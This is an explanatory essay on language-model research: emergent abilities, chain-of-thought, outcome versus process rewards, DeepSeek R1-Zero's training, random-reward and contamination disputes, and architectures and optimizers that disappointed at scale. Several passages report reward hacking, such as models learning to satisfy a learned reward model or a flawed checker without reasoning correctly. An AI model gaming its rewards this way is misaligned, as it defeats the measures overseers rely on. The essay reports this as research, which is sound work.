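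Two later studies measured language models on more ordinary tasks without all-or-nothing scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on MMLU and on C-Eval, another set of exam questions. The probability of the correct answer and the Brier score both stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then began to improve. This appears to contradict the LaMDA result, but the LaMDA study used different models and tasks and plotted scores against size instead of loss. A curve that starts to bend at some point is also less dramatic than a sudden leap. Still, neither measure showed any earlier progress that all-or-nothing scoring could have hidden.

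*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) is a more direct challenge because it tracks the probability of the correct token, the p in the formula. That probability itself rose sharply, both during training and from one model size to the next. Chance partly determined when an ability appeared. Of two models the same size, one could have it and the other lack it only because they started from different random weights.

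If that holds for large models, a graph with one model at each size can mislead in a way neither side of the original dispute considered. Repeating the whole series might put the jump at a different size, and averaging many runs might show a gradual rise in the share of models with the ability. Companies rarely train their largest model twice, so even with a perfect theory of how scale affects p, a forecaster could at best give the probability that the next one will be able to do a task.

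## Long reasoning learned from rewards for correct answers

The examples in a few-shot prompt usually pair a question with its answer. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google added the steps in between. For *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they wrote eight such examples by hand. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The written steps are that the cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, and the answer comes after them. A model given these examples tends to write out its own steps, known as a chain of thought, for a new problem.

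Chain-of-thought prompting, which gives a model examples with worked reasoning steps, more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues also tried examples with a row of dots in place of the steps, and examples with the steps after the answer. Neither did much better than examples without steps, so the benefit apparently depends on writing meaningful steps before the answer.

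Nye and colleagues had already gotten models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", mainly for tasks involving computer programs, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). But prompting involves no training, and many researchers had definite ideas about what kind of training better reasoning would need.

### What researchers thought the training would need

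One way to teach a model to reason was to fine-tune it on solutions written by people, but Wei and colleagues pointed out that large collections of good written reasoning are expensive. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own attempts. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, while a process reward scores each step. In principle, the process reward seems better. If a solution goes wrong at step 15 of 20, an outcome reward marks the first 14 steps as badly as the rest. It also gives full marks to a solution whose mistakes cancel out.

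*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) provided the best-known evidence for step-by-step feedback. The OpenAI team had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions, and used the labels to train a reward model, a second network that estimates the probability that each step is correct. It scores a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities. The team trained another reward model on final answers alone. When each reward model picked the best of 100 attempts at each question from recent science and mathematics exams, the one trained on steps was right 72.9% of the time and the one trained on final answers 63.8%. Taking the most common answer gave 61.3%.

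These experiments used reward models to choose between finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, though they called doing so a natural next step. Their result was still easy to take as advice for training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists process feedback as an improvement of about 8% over outcome feedback. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) still describes process feedback as significantly better, and names four projects from that year that had automated the labelling of steps. These projects judged a step by completing the solution from that point many times and counting how often the answer was correct.

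Tree search had supporters too, because it had worked in Go. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an investor's introduction to an interview, calls the combination of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. None of this is a dated forecast, and nobody seems to have written down a probability that outcome rewards alone would fail to produce long reasoning, so the evidence of what researchers expected is what they published and chose to build.

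Some earlier work suggested the opposite. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. A model attempts some problems, trains on those of its solutions that reached the right answer, and repeats the process. Their 6-billion-parameter model still solved only 10.7% of the math problems in GSM8K. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind tried a version of the method with a 70-billion-parameter model in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). The table shows the model's results when they took the most common of its 96 answers to each problem.

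| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| None (five worked examples in the prompt) | 41.5% | – |
| Reward for final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

Rewarding correct final answers produced almost as many right answers as imitating thousands of human solutions, but more of those answers came from faulty reasoning. The people who checked the steps often disagreed, so the figures in the last column are rough. Uesato and colleagues reduced the rate of faulty reasoning to 5.5% by training against a reward model that had learned only from final answers.

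Lightman and colleagues knew of this result. They had used a stronger model, more human feedback and harder problems, and any of these might explain why process feedback did so much better in their study. The difference between choosing solutions and learning to write them might also explain it, so a careful reader in 2023 had good reason to be unsure of the cause.

### o1 and R1-Zero

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that wrote a long chain of thought before it answered. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam for strong American high-school students. The company's earlier model GPT-4o scored 12%, or 9.3% according to a table in the same announcement. o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed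 an alien of extraordinary ability* reports that it was surprisingly hard to write puzzles that o1 couldn't solve.

OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning but did not explain what it had rewarded. In an online discussion that van Doorn (2024) started the same day, Jason Rute compared the approach to programs that prove theorems using search and reinforcement learning. Process rewards, which score each step of the reasoning, were another reasonable guess, since Lightman, who had worked on them, was on the o1 team.

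DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a recipe in January 2025, and it was simpler than either guess. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which Nature published in revised form that September, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without human-written solutions or step-by-step rewards. Its starting point was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and had been through pretraining only. Each training step went like this:

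1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with its reasoning first and its final answer last.
2. A program checks every answer, by comparing it with the known solution or by running the model's code on test cases. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. (There is also a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.)
3. The program compares each reward with the others for the same question, which gives the answer's advantage.
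4. Training makes every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

Two limits keep the last step from changing the model too abruptly. A penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a recent copy of itself, and clipping removes the incentive to raise or lower a probability by more than a set fraction in one update.

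The advantage is

(reward − group average) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose a group has four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. In general, if a fraction p of the group is correct, a correct answer gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). A rare success therefore has a large effect. For example, a single success among 16 answers gets an advantage of 3.87.

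If all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about correctness from that group. The method therefore depends on problems that the model can already solve sometimes. If the model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, about 15% of groups of 16 will contain at least one correct answer, compared with only about one group in 625 if its chance is one in 10,000.

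### What happened during training

R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Using the most common of many answers raised the score to 86.7%. Its accuracy on the hardest problems in MATH rose from about 55% to 90%. This stage of training used 512 graphics chips for around 198 hours. Renting them would cost about $200,000, not counting the much larger cost of pretraining.

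The answers also grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. The model checked its work and tried other approaches more often. DeepSeek's team counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. In the middle of one algebra problem, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The team said it was an aha moment for them as well, which is evidence of surprise, although they wrote this after seeing the result.

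This growth was only partly spontaneous. Both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum answer length from about 33,000 tokens to about 66,000. The word "wait" became common at roughly the same time, after step 8,000.

Early in the project, the team had tried the methods that many people expected to be necessary. They report that process rewards disappointed them for three reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and it is hard to judge whether a step is correct. A model trained against a learned reward model also learns to score well without reasoning well (reward hacking), so the reward model needs retraining, which takes more computing resources. The team still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, the use that Lightman and colleagues had tested.

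Tree search failed for different reasons. There are exponentially more ways to continue a text than there are legal moves in Go, so the team limited how far each branch could grow, and the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a network to estimate how promising a half-finished solution was, and the team could not train one good enough to keep improving the model.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives no measurements for these failures and cautions that the methods might work for other teams. The attempts still suggest that the team was not confident in outcome rewards, because a confident team would have had less reason to spend time on the alternatives.

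### What the base model could already do

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, already produced the "aha" kind of self-correction before any reinforcement learning. Training made it more frequent, which is a smaller and more predictable change than teaching a model to reflect, as dramatic accounts of R1-Zero say it did.

The same paper identifies a bias in the training method that can make wrong answers longer. In the usual version, the program averages an answer's penalty over its tokens. A penalty of 0.58 comes to 0.0058 per token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but 0.00058 per token in one of 1,000, so among wrong answers, training favors the longer ones. The rise in accuracy is therefore much better evidence of improved reasoning than the growth in answer length, which this bias can also produce.

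Pretraining may also have supplied examples of long reasoning. DeepSeek's team acknowledge that their web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether this mattered, they repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematical model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. It scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version with ordinary fine-tuning. That gain cannot have come from text copied from o1 or its successors, but ordinary mathematical writing may have helped, since it often includes second thoughts and corrections.

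### Whether many tries close the gap

The most influential challenge came in April 2025 from Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k. Here is an invented example with two problems and two models:

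| Model | Chance per try, problem A | Chance per try, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 10% | 10% | 99.9% |
| Trained | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

With one try, the trained model is five times as good as the base model, but with 64 tries it is only half as good. Yue and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better than base models when given few tries but worse when given many. The base models could also already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. The researchers concluded that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't enable it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

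This is plausible because training can only reinforce answers that the model has written, and making one approach more likely makes others less likely. But pass@k can overstate ability by counting lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get any given problem right within 1,000 tries about 63% of the time. Guessing is less likely to explain the programming results, because random text almost never passes a set of tests.

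Whether a solution is "already in" the base model is also a matter of degree. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible text. If a model would need a billion attempts to produce a proof, and training reduces that to ten, most people would say the training has added an ability. Having many attempts also helps only if someone can tell which one is right. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on the 2024 AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4%, whereas DeepSeek's finished model, R1, scored 79.8% with one answer per problem.

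Others have replied that the limit comes from how people run the training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can go beyond its base model when it trains on a curriculum, which arranges problems so that the model can build up to hard ones. This addresses the weakness in the advantage formula, since the model learns nothing from a hard problem until it sometimes solves it, and training on easier problems first raises its chances.

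Yue and colleagues found that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can add new patterns of reasoning. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after its own reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on R1's answers. R1 is a much larger model, so this comparison shows the value of a strong teacher model more than any limit on learning from rewards.

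### Gains from random rewards

If a checker accepts right answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability f, the average reward is t − f higher for right answers. If the checker decides by coin flip, t and f are equal, and a model should learn nothing about mathematics. But when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another Alibaba model, with random rewards in 2025, its accuracy on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewards for wrong answers also improved its scores.

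*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute that followed. The Llama and OLMo2 models improved little under the same training, or got worse, and Qwen's gain largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. Shao and colleagues attributed Qwen's gain to clipping, which limits the proportion by which an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, an update can raise a token's probability from 50% to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so random updates may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen already tended to reason in the style of computer code, which works well on mathematics.

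Another group suspected contamination, meaning that the training text included test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a set of uncontaminated problems, only correct rewards gave a stable improvement. A third group calculated that the clipping effect was too small to matter. It also found gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributed them to the model's initial strength.

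*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the contamination explanation and proposes that misleading rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studies the effect and argues that its reinforcement learning problems do not overlap with Qwen's earlier training data. But Qwen may still have seen the test problems, which is what would inflate its score.

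Contamination can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and rewarded the answers by coin toss. A version of OLMo-2 trained this way rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real held-out questions, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Without the mathematical instruction, the result was very different. The model can't have learned any mathematics from random tokens, so the training must have brought out something it could already do, perhaps including a habit of setting out its answer properly. It is less clear why other researchers saw almost no gain in OLMo-2, but they used different prompts, settings and versions of the model.

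These results show that a rising score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a model learned anything from its rewards. An experimenter needs a second run with random rewards for comparison, which few people before 2025 would have thought worth the computing time. R1-Zero may still have learned from its rewards. R1, which DeepSeek built with the same kind of rewards plus some fine-tuning, solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, an exam written after R1 was trained. Qwen's gains from random rewards largely disappeared on that exam.

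### How predictable the training is

OpenAI's smooth curves show results from one system, and its announcement includes no forecast made beforehand. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their answers grew longer and more repetitive, and they improved little on AIME problems. The training worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. Someone extrapolating from the two small models would have predicted failure. But the training later succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, so size was not the only factor, and a small model could also benefit if its pretraining included enough mathematics.

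Work from 2026 makes the base model look even more important. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports that two versions of a model changed by different amounts when researchers trained them on identical answers with identical random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the effect of training depends on the pattern of the checker's mistakes, the model's existing tendencies, and the training budget together with the supply of accurate rewards. A weak model may never produce a wrong answer that the checker accepts, while a stronger one finds such an answer and learns to repeat it. A scaling law fitted to one model and one checker may therefore fail when either changes.

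### Beyond mathematics and code

DeepSeek's scores show how unevenly the gains spread. DeepSeek-V3 in the table is the same base model with conventional training after pretraining.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
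| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was excellent at science questions, which have answers a program can check, but poor at following instructions, scoring below its base model's 58.6. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. R1 did better in these areas because the team added human-style examples, ordinary fine-tuning data and rewards based on human preferences. Software repair improved little, which the team attributed to slow tests that made large-scale training impractical. OpenAI had seen a similar pattern in 2024, when people strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis and mathematics but not for some writing tasks.

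R1 also beat DeepSeek-V3 on questions about non-technical subjects such as the humanities and social sciences. This surprised DeepSeek's team, who suggested that a long chain of thought helps the model understand the question. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) extended the method to questions about images, using a model with only 2 billion parameters. There too, answers grew during training only when the researchers let them be long enough.

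In other domains, the main obstacle is checking answers. For writing and general helpfulness, DeepSeek had to use a learned reward model, and in one run the reward kept rising while the trained model got worse at programming. DeepSeek therefore used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. It even left proofs out of the math training problems because a proof's correctness is hard to check.

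## Expected advances that did not pay off at scale

DeepSeek's team tried process rewards and tree search, had little success with either, and succeeded with a simpler method. Many other ideas have disappointed people who had good reason to back them. Some came from leading researchers and worked well on small problems but never became part of leading systems. The famous cases illustrate how this happens, but researchers who re-ran dozens of published ideas under the same conditions provide better evidence of how often it does.

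### Training one layer at a time

In 2006, few researchers could train a network with many layers, because the training signal tended to fade as it passed backwards from the output to the early layers. Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues proposed training the layers one at a time, without labels. The first layer learned patterns in the raw data, the second learned patterns in the first layer's output, and so on. Ordinary training with labels then adjusted the whole network. This method, layer-by-layer unsupervised pretraining, helped revive interest in deep networks and was the usual way to train them for several years.

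In 2010, Dan Cireșan and colleagues trained large networks on handwritten digits without pretraining, using a graphics chip, and misclassified only 0.35% of the test digits. A year later, Xavier Glorot and colleagues found that networks whose units compute max(0, x) could do as well without pretraining as with it when labelled data were plentiful. AlexNet then won the 2012 ImageNet contest without pretraining, though its designers wrote that they still expected it to help. Faster chips, more labelled data and better units had solved the problem that made pretraining useful.

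Layer-by-layer unsupervised pretraining had fallen out of favour by 2013, but the broader idea of learning from unlabelled data later became central to deep learning. Language models pretrain on unlabelled text, though they train all their layers together.

### Capsule networks

A convolutional network can detect eyes, a nose and a mouth without keeping a precise record of how they are arranged. Hinton had long considered this a serious flaw. In 2017, Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton presented CapsNet, a network made of capsules. A capsule outputs several numbers, which together describe an arrow. The arrow's length represents how likely it is that some part, such as a nose, is present, and its direction represents the part's position, size and angle. The network then assigns parts to larger objects:

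1. Each part's capsule predicts the arrow of every larger object the part might belong to. A tilted nose, for example, implies a tilted face.
2. The network compares the predictions. If the eyes, nose and mouth all imply the same face, it strengthens their connections to the capsule for that face.
3. It repeats this a few times, so that each part should end up belonging mainly to one object. The result should be a parse tree, a hierarchy of parts and wholes.

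Capsule networks were designed to represent an object as a hierarchy of parts, called a parse tree, which should help them recognize objects from unfamiliar viewpoints and learn from fewer examples. But *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reported that, despite major efforts, nobody had scaled CapsNet, an implementation of this idea, to datasets of a reasonable size. The paper found no parse trees in trained CapsNets and therefore argued that scaling the design beyond toy examples is most likely impossible.

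That is stronger evidence than a run of failed attempts because it concerns the mechanism that was supposed to produce the benefit, but it applies to CapsNet, not to every network that might represent parts and wholes. *Vanishing Activations* (2023) proposes a different cause, that too few capsules become active as layers are added, and suggests that a modified design could fix this. It also notes that capsule networks still had the best results on small datasets that test recognition from new viewpoints. So the original promise was partly fulfilled, but only on problems too small to matter much in practice.

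### Networks with external memory

A recurrent network's running memory is a fixed set of numbers. *Neural Turing Machines* (2014) describes a network with a separate memory, a table that it can read from and write to. To read, the network gives every row a weight and takes the weighted average,

r = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + w_N M_N,

where M₁ to M_N are the rows. Because a small change in the weights makes a small change in r, gradient descent can teach the network where to look. The network learned simple procedures such as copying and sorting from examples. A 2015 survey, *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015), notes that a standard recurrent network without the external memory did not generalize well to longer inputs.

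Expectations for the neural Turing machine were high. In *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) called it more expressive than all previously considered models, and also imagined connecting networks to databases, search engines and theorem verifiers. In 2016 a successor, the differentiable neural computer, answered artificial questions and found shortest paths, according to *Neural Attention Memory* (2023).

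A network that can represent a procedure may still be bad at learning it. "Neural Turing Machines" (2014) notes that recurrent networks can already simulate any procedure if they are wired properly. External memory also made training slow, because each step depends on what the network read at the step before, so the network cannot process a long text all at once. The transformer, introduced in 2017, processes all the positions in a training text in parallel, and each token can still look up any earlier one by its content. It probably displaced external memory because it provides much of the same benefit and runs efficiently on graphics chips, though no experiment has isolated that cause.

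Work on the original idea continues, and *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) addresses the speed problem. Zaremba and Sutskever's wider hope has largely come true in a different way, since chatbots now use search engines and run programs by writing requests as text.

### Re-running the published improvements

Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer, nearly always with results showing that the change helps. Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt many of these changes in one codebase at Google for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They trained each version on the same text with the same settings, then fine-tuned it on three kinds of language task. They also trained each version separately on translation. The standard model had 223 million parameters.

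Of the 51 transformer variants reported, 15 ended pretraining with a lower loss than the standard transformer's 1.838, and 36 did not. Only eight lowered the loss by more than 0.02. Five of those eight used gated linear units, a small change in which one set of numbers in a layer controls how much of another set passes through. The other three had two to five times as many parameters as the standard transformer but used only a fraction of them for each token.

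Narang and colleagues were surprised by how few changes helped, and checked for mistakes. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. To see whether different settings would help, they also tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss early in training fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard model's 2.182. They argue that a useful change shouldn't need much special tuning, but tuning one variant doesn't show whether the others needed different settings.

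Several of the successful variants had been invented in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used for their tests. They concluded that many improvements may depend on details of the code their inventors tested them in. One of the successful variants, a gated unit called SwiGLU, became a standard component of later models.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer modifications and a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They measured average accuracy on 12 language tests and trained the standard model three times to see how much its score varied by chance. Six modifications appeared to help, but only two remained after a correction for making 19 comparisons. One of those two broke down during training at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

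Softpick, the only method whose gain passed the correction for multiple comparisons, sets the weakest attention weights to exactly zero. It raised accuracy from 48.3% to 49.2%. This gain is less certain than it looks, because the correction treats the random variation between runs as known when it was estimated from only three runs. In a direct comparison of three runs of each model, the probability of so large a difference by chance was about 0.5%, or about 10% after multiplying by 19 for the number of comparisons.

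Loss also predicted accuracy poorly for some modifications. Replacing the usual attention formula with one based on a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points.

### Rankings that change with size

Comparing architectures at only one model size can also mislead researchers about which is best at other sizes. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models with ten architectures, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table gives scores on the SuperGLUE language tests for models of only roughly matched sizes.

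| Size | Standard transformer | Evolved Transformer | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (about 16 million) | 56.9 | 57.1 | 48.8 |
| Small (about 60 million) | 65.3 | 66.2 | 51.1 |
| Base (about 220 million) | 74.0 | 70.5 | 53.4 |
| Large (0.7 to 1 billion) | 78.3 | 77.1 | 52.4 |
| XL (2 to 3 billion) | 81.5 | 78.3 | – |

The Evolved Transformer, a design found by computer search, did slightly better than the standard transformer at the two smallest sizes and worse at all the others. Performer, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute, almost stopped improving as it grew. Of all the designs tested, the standard transformer gained most from added scale, although others beat it at particular sizes. A researcher who could run only small experiments could therefore have reported a real gain that disappeared at larger sizes.

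### Faster optimizers

Most large training runs have adjusted the weights with an optimizer called AdamW, which scales the change to each weight separately, according to that weight's recent gradients. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats a layer's gradients as one matrix. Used directly, such a matrix would usually change the weights a lot in a few directions and only a little in many others, and Muon makes the changes equally large in all of them. Inventors of new optimizers have commonly claimed that their methods train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW does.

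*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives after tuning each one carefully. It defined speed-up as the number of training tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimizer needs.

| Model size | Best speed-up over well-tuned AdamW |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion parameters | up to 1.4 times |
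| 0.3 to 0.5 billion | about 1.3 times |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1 times |

Much of the advantage claimed for alternatives to AdamW came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. Many earlier comparisons had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate made it up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, the alternatives' remaining speed-up brought no improvement on benchmarks. Wen and colleagues extrapolated their results and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

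Small tuning errors matter so much because loss falls slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of roughly 40% in compute (2%/0.05). Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this calculation in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* and suspect that the speed-ups shrink because the larger models are poorly tuned. When they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay by rules suited to each optimizer, Muon stayed close to 1.4 times as fast from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but this advantage quickly vanished with the wrong rules.

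The original team later partly adopted a similar view. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) still found a gain of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. But the gain rose to 20–30% when they held the overall size of each weight matrix constant instead of relying on weight decay. At 8 billion parameters, the modified Muon finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though they chose the settings by hand.

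Companies have adopted Muon for very large models. Moonshot AI used a version of it for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that Muon made training faster and more stable in models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on a 30-billion-parameter model while processing two or three times as much text per step. None of these results tests the exact prediction for 7 billion parameters, but together they make it look unlikely that Muon's advantage generally shrinks as models grow.

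Muon's advantage still depends on what people measure. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison on equal data, but AdamW was ahead on small language models given equal training time, because a basic version of Muon spent over half the time on its own calculations. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning. A fair test in 2025 could thus support the conclusion that Muon's advantage was smaller than claimed, but not that Muon was useless for large models.

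### Ideas that paid off late

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters than it uses for each token. DeepSeek-V4's largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, about 3%, per token. Robert Jacobs, Hinton and colleagues described mixtures of experts in 1991, but the idea had little influence on leading language models for about three decades. It was hard to keep the router from overusing a few experts, and the experts need a lot of memory and fast connections between chips.

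One of the warning signs, a poor result for a large mixture-of-experts model, was false. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, the largest such model, with about 30 billion parameters, did worse than one with 4 billion, but they cautioned that they had scaled it up badly and that readers should not take it as typical. In Narang and colleagues' tests, two mixture-of-experts models had the lowest losses of all.

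Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed diffusion models in 2015. Training adds random noise to images and teaches a network to remove it, so that the network can later turn pure noise into a new image step by step. Few people used the method at first, because generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones, gave sharper results. Most researchers found those networks more promising, though hardly anyone had shown that diffusion could not work. In 2020, Jonathan Ho and colleagues simplified the training and produced high-quality images, and within two years the best-known image generators used diffusion.

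### Cheaper attention

Ordinary attention, also called full attention, compares every token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the comparisons. A text of a million tokens needs about 500 billion comparisons in each attention head. The model must also store a key for every token, which it compares with later tokens, and a value, which holds the information passed to them.

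Linear attention avoids both costs by changing the formula. A token looks for information with a list of numbers called a query, q. Full attention weights each earlier value v by exp(q·k), where k is its key. Linear attention uses f(q)·f(k) instead, for some simple function f. Leaving aside a step that makes the weights add up to 1, the result can then be rearranged as

f(q) × [f(k₁)v₁ + f(k₂)v₂ + f(k₃)v₃ + …].

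The part in brackets does not depend on the query, so the model can store it as one table of fixed size and add to it after each token. But the stored values can interfere with one another. In the simplest version, they stay separate only if their keys are at right angles to one another, and if each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can meet that condition.

Linear attention has spread as part of a mixture with full attention, even though Performer, a linear attention model, stalled in Tay and colleagues' experiments, which suggested that the approach would fail at scale. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) lists Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Hunyuan-TurboS among the models that combine the two. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three linear layers for each full one. Its linear layers add to the table only the difference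 between a new value and what is already stored for that key, and they let old information fade at different rates. Other companies reduce the computation and storage that full attention needs. DeepSeek-V4 merges the records of neighbouring tokens, and in some layers each token attends to only a selection of them. With a million tokens of text, it needs 27% of the computation per new token, and 10% of the storage for keys and values, that the previous DeepSeek model needed.

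Nobody has shown that a leading model can do without some way to look up individual tokens. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, reviewed 59 model releases up to September 2026 and compared 11 of the strongest open models. Designs still varied, but the strongest models continued to look up individual tokens. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* offers theoretical support, showing that on the tasks it analyses, even a huge number of extra linear-attention layers adds little to what a few full-attention layers can do. This is a worst-case result about what a network can represent, so it may matter little for ordinary text. The evidence in 2026 supports using less full attention but leaves open whether models could drop it entirely.

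### Telling "failed" from "not yet"

Hyper-connections replace the single path carrying information between a transformer's layers with several parallel ones. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, they lowered accuracy by 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters, and training broke down at 3 billion. DeepSeek's team had encountered the same instability. They fixed it by requiring the numbers in the matrix that mixes the paths to be non-negative and to add up to 1 in every row and column, which keeps signals from growing as they pass through many layers. DeepSeek-V4 uses this constrained version. Zhao and colleagues' negative result was correct for the design they tested, but it is weak evidence about the constrained one.

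Attention residuals, which let a layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers, lowered accuracy by 6 points in the same tests. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that a variant improved next-token prediction by 8.2% in a model with 7.6 billion parameters. This evidence is less convincing than in the first case, because the variant's inventors ran the comparison themselves, and Narang and colleagues found that such gains often fail to appear elsewhere.

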